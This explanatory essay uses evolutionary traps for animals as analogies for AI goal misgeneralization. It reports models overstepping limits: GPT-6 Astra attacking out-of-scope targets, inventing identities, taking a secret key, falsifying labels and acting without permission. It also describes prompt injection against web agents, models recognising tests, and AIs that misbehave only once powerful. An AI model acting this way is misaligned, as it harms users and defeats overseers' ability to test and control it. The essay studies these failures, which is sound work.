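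For an AI system, "survivable" has to refer to the people affected as well as the system itself. A model that deletes a company's only copy of its records can carry on working, but the company can't get the records back. For the company, this is a trap with a single encounter. Small, reversible trials could help, much as small samples help a rat. But a rat takes small samples of foods it recognises as new, and whether AI systems can recognise new situations is a separate question.

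The comparison is weaker on the source of feedback, since a rat's nausea comes from its own body, while a model depends on its designers or its input. That is a disadvantage when people miss the harm, but it also lets designers warn a model about a mistake it has never made. Kelliher and Munger note that rats, by contrast, don't seem to learn from a sick companion which food to avoid.

The mice suggest a further limit, because feedback can make a system better at reaching whatever goal it already has, including a proxy goal. Suppose a model's designers want it to repair a program, but it has learned to make the program's tests pass. Each failed test gives immediate feedback, identifies a specific problem and does no lasting damage, so it meets all three conditions. The model can use that feedback to find the fault in the program or a way to change the test. If test results are its only feedback,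 repairing the program and changing the test will both count as success. Feedback can correct the goal only if it differs between a repaired program and an altered test.

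## Does it matter that a human designed the trap?

People designed pheromone traps, and the slow poisons that rats fail to learn to avoid, by studying the animals they wanted to kill. Nobody designed street lamps to catch moths. Writers on AI use both pheromone traps and street lamps as analogies for goal misgeneralization, but a designed trap is a poor guide to how often an AI system will go wrong by chance, because the trap's designer searched for something that would work.

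Accidental traps can be easy to dismantle, since nobody wants the animals they catch. The beer bottles that attracted male Australian beetles had small bumps around the base, which made them look like a cluster of females. Robertson and Blumstein's *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* reports that the males went back to real females once the manufacturer removed the bumps. Solar panels attract egg-laying aquatic insects for the same reason that asphalt does, but a white grid on the panel removes the attraction. The maker of a moth trap, however, wants to catch moths, and if they started to avoid the trap, the maker would change it until it worked again.

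### How a pheromone trap works

A small capsule in a glue trap releases a synthetic scent. Traps for the webbing clothes moth typically use two compounds that females produce, according to *Insect Distribution in a Vacant Multi-Level Office Building*, which describes 212 such traps in a building in Switzerland.

A real female has a body, moves around and can lay eggs. The trap provides her scent without anything that normally comes with it. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun when they moved the coin away from the wall.

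A trap with a single cue works only if the animal will act on that cue alone. Male codling moths prefer the scent when they can also see a female, according to *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*. The beetles responded to the size, colour and texture of brown bottles but were not attracted to green ones, so a bottle with only some of the right features would not have fooled them.

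Glue traps are also less deadly than they look. Neil writes in his essay on moth traps that a trap gets rid of three quarters of a moth population in less than a day. But the trap catches only males, so if half the moths are female, it can't remove more than half the population. Even catching three quarters of the males may not be enough, because *Latest Developments in Insect Sex Pheromone Research and Its Application* reports that traps must catch 80–95% of males to reduce a population effectively.

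A trap has to catch such a high share of males because each one it misses can mate with several females. Suppose there are 100 males and 100 females, and each male can mate with five females. If a trap catches 75 males, the other 25 can still mate with every female. If it catches 90, the other ten can mate with only 50. The trap also has to catch the males before they mate. *Assessment of the Attraction Range of Sex Pheromone Traps* reports that in trials with click beetles, about 20% of males escaped even when the traps were very close together, partly because some males don't respond to the scent at all. In warehouses, people use pheromone traps mostly to find out whether a pest is present.

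### Traps that wildlife managers set

*Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) explains how people can use evolutionary traps to control pests. It defines these traps as unintended results of environmental change, and says that setting one on purpose can turn it into a form of deception, like mimicry.

Their main example is a campaign that removed more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters killed 84% of the goats from the ground and another 15% from the air. Earlier campaigns had failed at this stage because the last few animals are the hardest to find. The managers therefore caught some female goats, put radio collars on them and released them. Hunters tracked these "Judas goats" as they sought out other goats, then shot the goats they joined. The managers also sterilized Judas goats and used hormones to bring them into heat,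 so that their scent would attract wary males. The campaign eventually killed every feral goat.

A Judas goat gives a true signal to the goats she joins, since they have found another goat, but it is now dangerous to be near her. Other traps exaggerate a cue. Cane toad tadpoles eat the eggs of their own species when they detect toad poison in the water, and adding a lot of the poison makes them eat as many eggs as they can. To protect maize from stem-boring moths, researchers identified plant scents that attract the moths. They then looked for plants that give off many of these scents but are bad for the larvae, and grew them around the crop.

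Robertson and colleagues also advise managers on how to stop animals from learning or evolving to avoid a trap. Managers can combine several cues or switch between them over time, whereas a street lamp stays the same when moths begin to avoid it. Another option is to target behaviour that is closely tied to survival or reproduction, because such behaviour tends to have little genetic variation for selection to act on.

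A trap can become this refined without anybody intending it. Bolas spiders give off chemicals that closely match the sex pheromone of certain female moths, then catch the approaching males with a sticky blob on a thread. They change the mixture during the night, which lets them catch males of different species. About 90% of the moths they catch are males of the species they are imitating. A spider doesn't need to understand any of this. Spiders whose scent attracted more moths presumably ate better and left more offspring.

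It matters whether some process shaped the trap according to how well it catches the animal, but not much whether that process was human design. Pest controllers shaped the glue trap this way and natural selection shaped the spider's trap, but nothing shaped the street lamp or the beer bottle according to how well they catch animals.

### Who is the moth?

Neil argues that the more you know, the smaller the "button" you need to press to get a result, and imagines a superintelligent system finding such buttons in people. A moth in a glue trap can't understand synthetic pheromones, or that somebody is killing it to protect their clothes, and people might understand a superintelligent system's methods no better.

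One reader replied that such buttons may not exist for every task, however intelligent the system is. Another pointed out that we already have foolproof ways to kill moths, such as heating the house to several hundred degrees, but we also want to keep the house. Neil answered that better knowledge lets people avoid collateral damage. For instance, a gene drive, which spreads a chosen gene through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would, could wipe out one species without directly affecting any other.

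This argument depends on the system's power and knowledge, not on what its goal is or how it got that goal. A system that had learned exactly what a dictator wanted could trigger these responses too, even though its goal had not misgeneralized. The CoinRun agent's goal did misgeneralize, but the agent had no power over anybody.

People who mix the two readings can draw conclusions that neither supports. If they think of the AI system as the moth, they may expect a system with the wrong goal to be easy to fool, and therefore not very dangerous. But Shah and colleagues' definition requires the system to keep its abilities, which could include the ability to deceive people. If they think of humans as the moths, they may take a system's ability to manipulate us as evidence that its goal is wrong. That ability is evidence of what the system knows about people, but we can't learn from it whether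 the goal is wrong, just as we can't learn from a glue trap whether the pest controllers' employer gave them good instructions.

The remedies are different too. More varied training may help with a misgeneralized goal, as it did in CoinRun. It won't do much about a system that knows how to manipulate people and has been told to. We might instead limit who can use that system or what it can do. Some stories about AI combine the two problems, with a system that learns a proxy goal and then manipulates people to achieve it. Anyone who tells such a story needs evidence for both the proxy goal and the manipulation.

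### Bad luck and a deliberate search

Suppose an AI system can meet 10,000 situations, and its proxy goal leads to the wrong action in one of them. If all the situations are equally common, the system fails once in 10,000 tries, but an adversary who knows about the bad situation can make the system fail every time.

In symbols, let $\ell(x)$ be how much the system loses in situation $x$, and let $q(x)$ be how often that situation comes up after a distribution shift. Then

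$$\text{loss under an ordinary shift} = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) \qquad \text{loss against an adversary} = \max_x \ell(x)$$

The loss on the right is never smaller than the one on the left, and can be thousands of times larger. An ordinary shift can still do a lot of damage if it makes the bad situation common. People did this to mayflies by laying asphalt near streams, but they didn't choose asphalt because mayflies would lay their eggs on it.

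Glue traps make proxy goals look more fragile than they are. Most smells in a house don't attract male clothes moths. The trap does, because it contains a scent that chemists copied from the females. It shows that the male's response to scent can mislead him, but not that this would often happen if nobody were trying to catch him.

Accidental traps give a better idea of what happens by chance, though they are still a biased sample. Robertson and Blumstein counted 100 species in 43 papers that clearly demonstrated a trap. They did not set out to count animals that coped with something new, and biologists have less reason to write papers about those.

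CoinRun is somewhere in between. Langosco and colleagues did not search for the levels where their agent did worst, so the experiment shows that goal misgeneralization doesn't need an adversary. But they chose to move the one feature that training had left ambiguous, and an ordinary change in a system's surroundings might not affect such a feature.

### Traps for AI agents

The closest AI counterpart of a glue trap is hostile input, which somebody writes to make a model misbehave. Hostile input is a particular problem for AI agents, which browse websites, send emails or buy things on a user's behalf. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

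Researchers at Google DeepMind call hostile web content of this kind "AI agent traps". According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents*, these traps turn agents' capabilities against them. The thief, for example, needs an agent that can make payments. The glue trap is similar in this respect, because it works only if the male is good at following a scent.

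*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* measured how often hostile instructions diverted six leading models from realistic tasks. They did so in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

Some of these failures might be goal misgeneralization. An agent could have learned to follow any instruction in its input, when its designers wanted it to follow its user's instructions. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as all the instructions come from the user. But the agent may have failed to work out who wrote the text, which would be closer to a capability failure. In either case, agents left their task 25% of the time when somebody was trying to divert them, and this figure is not an estimate of how often they do so on ordinary websites.

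### Regret, and why rare cases teach so little

Searching for a system's weaknesses can also improve the system if developers use the results to train it. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* lists training on hostile examples among the defences the researchers suggest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to proxy goals.

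One game puts a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. Most mazes with the cheese somewhere else are distinguishing cases, where the two goals lead to different behavior.

Suppose that the cheese is worth 1 point, that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing cases, and that a mouse which always heads for the corner gets nothing in those. Its average reward in training is

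$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

A perfect mouse would average 1, so a mouse that follows the proxy loses only 1% of the reward. If training stops when the score is within 1% of the best possible, it may stop while the mouse still follows the proxy. The mouse would then average 0.1 in a set of mazes where the cheese is in the corner in only 10% of them, and 0 where the cheese is never in the corner.

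Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing cases in training and $\beta$ their share in later use. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far the agent's average reward may still be below the best possible when training ends, and let $C$ be an amount of reward that the agent can lose by following the proxy in each distinguishing case. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Their first theorem is that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy is good enough to pass training but pursues the proxy perfectly in later use, where its average reward is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

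The proof follows the example. The policy does as well as possible in the ordinary cases and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing case, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this policy.

The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible average reward in a level and the reward the agent actually averages there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, then

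$$\text{regret}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

During training, an adversary (another part of the training program) looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on them. This is called "minimax regret" because the aim is to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible. If walls block off the cheese in a maze, no mouse can score there, so the regret is zero and a search for high regret would not favour that maze. An adversary that looked only for low rewards would pick such mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from practising on them.

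By the second theorem, if an agent's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. In this setting the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level, and the smallest achievable worst regret is zero. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so is its average regret over any mix of levels. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in some mazes, so it fails this standard badly even though it passed the ordinary one.

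### How well does the search work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games:

| Game | Usual training level | Test level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys as well as open chests |

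The share of distinguishing levels in training was either zero or between 0.001% and 10%. In ordinary training, which drew levels at random from this fixed mix, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well in the usual training levels and reached the corner or the dish in the test levels, so this was not a capability failure.

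Training with an adversary usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version led to the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The simplest adversary stored levels where regret was high and made the agent replay them. A stronger one also made altered copies of those levels. Given the exact regret for each level, the stronger adversary largely prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. In ordinary training, with 256 levels per round, an agent would meet a level that rare only about once in 390 rounds.

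To calculate exact regret, the researchers had a program work out the best possible score in each maze. Nobody can do this for most real tasks, so they also tried estimating the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far in a level. With this estimate, the stronger adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent seldom got a high score by chance in the levels with only three chests, so its highest score there was low and its estimated regret was too small. The adversary therefore passed over the levels the agent most needed to practise on. Even some agents that did well overall failed to get the cheese in particular places in a maze.

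The adversary also has to be able to produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, it could copy one but couldn't make one from an ordinary level, so it didn't help when training contained none. When the researchers let it move the cheese, it found distinguishing levels by itself and the agent learned the intended goal. The researchers didn't have to specify which proxy to look for, but they did have to include the cheese's position among the things the adversary could change.

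The method also relies on the reward being right in rare situations, which designers are least likely to have thought about. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary may keep choosing those levels, and the agent will get more practice at the wrong thing. The second theorem gives no guarantee about situations the adversary can't create. For example, a mouse that had practised on every arrangement of walls and cheese could still eat the first poisoned cheese it found.

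## Can an AI system notice that it has left its training environment?

The mouse in the maze had never encountered poisoned cheese, and its training could not have taught it what poison is. A large language model has read about poison, glue traps and goal misgeneralization. It might therefore notice that its situation has changed, realize that its usual response no longer gives its designers what they want, and stop. A moth cannot do this, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about capable AI systems from animal traps.

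### Four steps to an escape

To escape in this way, a system has to

1. detect that its situation has changed,
2. work out what its designers would want in the new situation,
3. be moved by that, so that it gives up the proxy goal, and
4. act on it, or hold back if it is still unsure.

A male moth at a glue trap does not notice that the trap is not a female, because he responds to its scent as he would to hers. A language model can often notice that its situation has changed and work out what its designers would want. Even if its weights are frozen, it can reason about its input and describe its designers' goals in words. If you describe CoinRun to one and ask what the designers would want once the coin has moved, it will probably say that they still want the agent to get the coin.

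Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the chances that the system manages each step, given that it managed the earlier ones. Then

$$\text{chance of escape} = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 95%, $p_3$ is 20% and $p_4$ is 90%. The system then escapes about 16% of the time. If it became perfect at detecting changes and working out what its designers want, this would rise only to 18%. Greater capability should help with both, but it is much less clear that it makes a system care what its designers want.

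### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

Suppose Ev, the designer of humans in Byrnes's thought experiment, came back and explained that she made sugar taste good so that people would get enough energy. Most people would find this interesting and carry on drinking diet cola, because understanding her goal wouldn't make them share it.

A language model can also learn about the intended goal without pursuing it. Training on text rewards the model for accurately predicting what people write, including about their goals. The model could use this knowledge to do what its designers want, or to predict which answers will get high ratings. If both uses lead to the same behaviour in training, training can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall.

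There is some evidence of models doing things they recognise as wrong. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In a subset of runs more likely to lead the model out of bounds, it always considered in its reasoning which targets were in scope, but still often attacked targets that weren't. For example, it wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers.

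Astra behaved like this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Much of the problem may therefore have been that Astra failed to work out what people wanted, not that it didn't care. OpenAI describes a similar habit in coding, where models tend to assume an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. The two runs under the more explicit instructions are harder to explain this way. But Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

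### Measuring whether models recognise tests

Researchers have mostly measured whether models detect the change between tests and real use. A model with high evaluation awareness could still miss other changes, such as a coin in an unusual place. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

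The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as public chats and coding sessions. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, for example whether the likely motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. Because different questions suit different models, they first used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of questions for each model. A transcript's score $s$ was the share of questions to which the model answered "test".

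They summarized the results with a standard measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these.

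The results depend a lot on what the model is asked and which model wrote the transcript. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it called at most 5% of them tests. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it called more than 89% of them tests. Every model also judged Claude's transcripts of real work to be more like real use than other models' transcripts. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly.

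Another method looks inside the model and doesn't require asking it anything. In 2025, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that signals inside one large model, Llama-3.3-70B, could separate test prompts from real ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in six models whose weights are public. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces at the end of prompt $x$, then the average difference is

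$$v = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \left( a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}}) \right)$$

They scored new prompts by how far $a(x)$ pointed along $v$. In the best layer of every model, this score separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7, though some layers did no better than chance. Chats and test questions also differ in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models of very different sizes and found that the internal signal grows predictably with model size.

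The six models' answers rarely mentioned that a prompt looked like a test. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 3,000 answers from each model, and it found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of them. When a model's internal representation of a prompt was more test-like, its answer was hardly more likely to mention a test.

### Awareness in developers' own tests

Developers usually report voiced awareness, which they measure by having another model read the reasoning a system writes before it answers or acts. Percentages from different sources are hard to compare because scoring rules differ. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 and reserves the top score for cases where awareness is central to the reasoning and clearly shapes the response. Other researchers report only whether the model voiced any awareness.

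OpenAI's figures for Astra come from two very different settings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding work and had Astra continue each one from partway through, while another model simulated the software tools' responses.

| Model | Setting | Share of runs with voiced awareness |
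|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

Astra voiced awareness of being tested far less often in simulated work than in Apollo's tests, which suggests that copying real tasks makes a test harder to recognise. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. It wrongly picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

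Other recent models show the same upward trend. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being evaluated in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Anthropic reported a further significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. These figures include only awareness that a model puts into words. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that researchers can see only part of the reasoning of many models.

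### How behaviour changes in a recognised test

An outlandish scenario may make a model suspect a test and also change its behaviour for some other reason. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't therefore isn't enough to show that the suspicion changed the behaviour. To address this, researchers have tried weakening the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested and observing how the model behaves.

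In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed signals for things like fake or suspicious content, the model voiced much less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report of a similar result for a later Claude model. Suppressing one signal of awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing other signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects.

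These experiments suggest that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But a signal for suspicious content probably does more than detect tests, and a less suspicious model may simply be easier to mislead. Strong interventions can also damage a model more broadly. When Heidari and colleagues pushed one model's internal signal too far, the model returned empty answers.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may try to pass a test they recognize, or comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems at stake. In the cases Bharadwaj summarizes from a study by AISI and the AI company Goodfire, voiced awareness made models look safer.

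A short calculation shows how much a recognised test can hide. Let $r$ be the share of test runs that the model recognises, and let $m_r$ and $m_u$ be its rates of misbehaviour in recognised and unrecognised runs. The overall rate in the test is $m = r\,m_r + (1-r)\,m_u$. Since $m_r$ can't be negative,

$$m_u \leq \frac{m}{1-r}$$

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Its rate in the runs it didn't recognise as tests could have been at most 0.34% if it recognised half of all runs, or 17% if it recognised 99%. We can't tell from Astra's statements which figure is closer, because it may have recognised more runs as tests than it said. Because Astra showed this awareness and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

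Anthropic declined to report full results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 that involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often recognised them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the model's system card.

Studies of lamps and bait traps do not have this problem. Even if the moths had been able to see Fabian and colleagues' cameras, being studied would not have made them behave better. An animal may act differently in a laboratory than outdoors, but not because it has worked out what the experimenter hopes to find.

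OpenAI has some evidence that awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's good results. In the simulated coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced awareness, the gap was about 57%. Awareness that the models didn't voice could still account for some of the gap.

### Mistaking real use for a test

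A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. Suppose that it suspects a test in 80% of tests and in 10% of real conversations, and that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. (These numbers are also invented.) Then

$$P(\text{test} \mid \text{suspicion}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.8\%$$

More than 99% of the model's suspicions that a conversation isn't real would be wrong. This might do no harm if suspicion makes the model behave well, because it would also behave well in many real conversations. But if the model believes that its actions have no consequences, it may become careless with somebody's real files. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

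### Caution in unfamiliar situations

A system that notices a change can also slow down or ask somebody. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that many safety failures come from distribution shift, which developers can't prevent because the world keeps changing after training. Plaut therefore proposes a research agenda on how a system can detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations and what it should do when it detects one.

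Plaut gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on a clear counter. One day there is a vase in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the robot's training. The robot can't work out which is right by getting better at making coffee, so it needs more information. Plaut suggests that it should ask a person for help and take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives. A language model has an advantage over this robot because it has read that people generally don't want their vases broken, but it can face the same ambiguity over what a particular user wants.

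Plaut and colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun. At every step, their agent could follow the policy it had learned in training or ask for help. If it asked, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. The aim was to score well while asking as rarely as possible. The baseline agent decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than this baseline. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. The best method was simply to have the agent ask for help with a fixed small probability at every step. The second best, also simple, was to have it ask when it had no strong preference for any action.

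It may seem strange that asking at random during a level works better than asking at random before it. The reason is that an agent that keeps failing takes more steps. If it asks with probability $q$ at each step, then

$$\text{chance that it has asked by step } t = 1 - (1-q)^t$$

With $q = 1\%$, an agent that gets the coin after 50 steps has had a 39% chance of asking. One that is still jumping against the wall after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. The method responds to a lack of success and never detects that the coin has moved.

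Plaut says that all the methods had moderate success at best, and that the most successful one works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the agent's proxy goal led it to delete files, waiting 500 steps would be far too long. A rat's neophobia is better suited to danger because it makes the rat hold back before it has eaten much. But the rat must first recognise the food as new, which the detection methods failed to do with the coin.

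One objection is that a system with the wrong goal may not ask for help. Plaut accepts that such a system would probably misreport its uncertainty, and says that the approach is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch a misaligned system afterwards. Plaut hopes to produce a system that is unsure what its objective is and therefore has a reason to find out. Another objection is that people can't answer questions from millions of agents. Plaut thinks that people shouldn't use agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to use them unsupervised anyway, and therefore also studies how agents can be cautious without outside help.

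Some kinds of caution don't require an AI system to notice that its environment has changed. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells its agents to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. In tests in realistic workplace software, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. A rule like this only requires the model to recognise a purchase, which is much easier than recognising a distribution shift, but somebody has to think of the dangerous actions in advance.

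An agent that asks for permission also has to wait for an answer. In AISI's cybersecurity test, Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it recognised in its reasoning that they were automated.

### Can anyone rehearse a large gain in power?

One reader objected to the breeding comparison, arguing that it is hard to test beforehand what an AI system would do once it could act without human control. Actually giving it that much power would be too dangerous, so the testers would have to pretend. But a system able to use such power could also see through the pretence. The reader compared this to testing what a person would do as emperor of the galaxy. The person would not believe the scenario, so we would learn little from their answers.

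The measurements support part of this argument. Newer models recognise tests better than older ones, and awareness depends on what the test is about. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered, not the realism of the scenario. If so, adding convincing detail won't stop a model from recognising a test that gives a chatbot control of an army. OpenAI could make its coding simulation realistic because it had thousands of real tasks to copy, but nobody has records of AI systems with that much power.

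But developers don't have to test the whole change at once. They can give a system a little real power, such as access to one account, and watch what it does. This needs no pretence. They can also look for small versions of the behaviour they fear in plausible, everyday tasks, where overstepping is a useful warning. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

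Good behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence. Suppose that we start with three equally likely possibilities. The system may be safe, it may be careless and overstep in 10% of small tests, or it may overstep only when it has enough power to get away with it. After 20 small tests without a problem, the probabilities are:

| Possibility | Chance of passing all 20 tests | Probability before | Probability after |
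|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 33% | 47% |
| Careless | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| Oversteps only with enough power | 100% | 33% | 47% |

The tests almost rule out carelessness, but they don't distinguish a safe system from one that is safe only while it is weak, and another 20 small tests wouldn't either. Bensinger's general, who gets one new soldier a day, is an example of the second kind. He need not be hiding anything, since he may never have thought about a coup until he had an army that could carry one out.

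How much this matters depends on how likely such a system is compared with the other two. A system with a crude proxy goal, like the CoinRun agent, pursues it whenever it can, so small tests should usually expose it. A system that seeks more resources will also have many small chances to take them, and would look safe only if it passed up nearly all of them. To do that, it would need either the ability to plan and wait or a goal that gives it no reason to overstep until it is powerful. Partial tests are therefore fairly good at finding simple failures, but become less reliable as systems get better at planning and at recognising tests.

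Uncertainty about whether a situation is real could make test results more reliable for a while, because a model that can't distinguish tests from real use has to behave in much the same way in both. A large gain in power would probably end this uncertainty, because a system that controlled a country's electricity could switch something off and see what happened. Developers can still decide how much power to hand over at a time, and smaller steps leave less behavior untested between one level and the next.

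## What do experiments on AI systems say about proxy goals?

Researchers can't test what an AI system would do with control of a country, but they have trained many agents and language models and watched what they do in unfamiliar situations. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 essay on the usual argument from evolution, holds that even poor evidence of this kind is now much better than a broad analogy. In 2005, when there was little else to go on, a comparison with evolution could reasonably have been part of someone's best guess about AI. Today we can train a system in almost any way we like and see how it behaves outside its training.

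The essay compares this to estimating how many people will die in a war. The average of past wars is a sensible starting point if we know nothing about the next one, but almost any fact about a particular war matters more than the average. The essay also describes how an analogy with animals misled people. In 2015, it seemed likely that any AI system capable of intelligent behaviour would have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do, but chatbots later held intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing anything.

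### How much can an analogy still add?

We can put the essay's point in terms of odds. If two pieces of evidence are independent, each one multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose the fraction is 1.5 for an analogy and 30 for an experiment on the system we want to know about. If we start from even odds, the experiment alone raises our probability to 97%, and adding the analogy raises it only to 98%.

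The best reply is that we often want to know about systems that don't exist yet, and an experiment on today's models is weaker evidence about those. If the experiment's fraction is only 2, it raises the probability to 67%, and the analogy then raises it to 75%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post that began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

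Moths resemble future AI systems even less than current models do, so animal traps don't necessarily fill the gap.

Animal analogies can also suggest what might go wrong in AI systems and what to test, even if they aren't good evidence. They are only one source of such ideas. One reader of the essay pointed out that we don't need evolution to see that a good training score leaves it uncertain how a system will behave outside training.

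Four such ideas come out of the animal traps:

- Goals that agree in training can separate later.
- Good performance in training doesn't show which goal a system learned.
- The most available cue tends to win.
- Wider experience helps.

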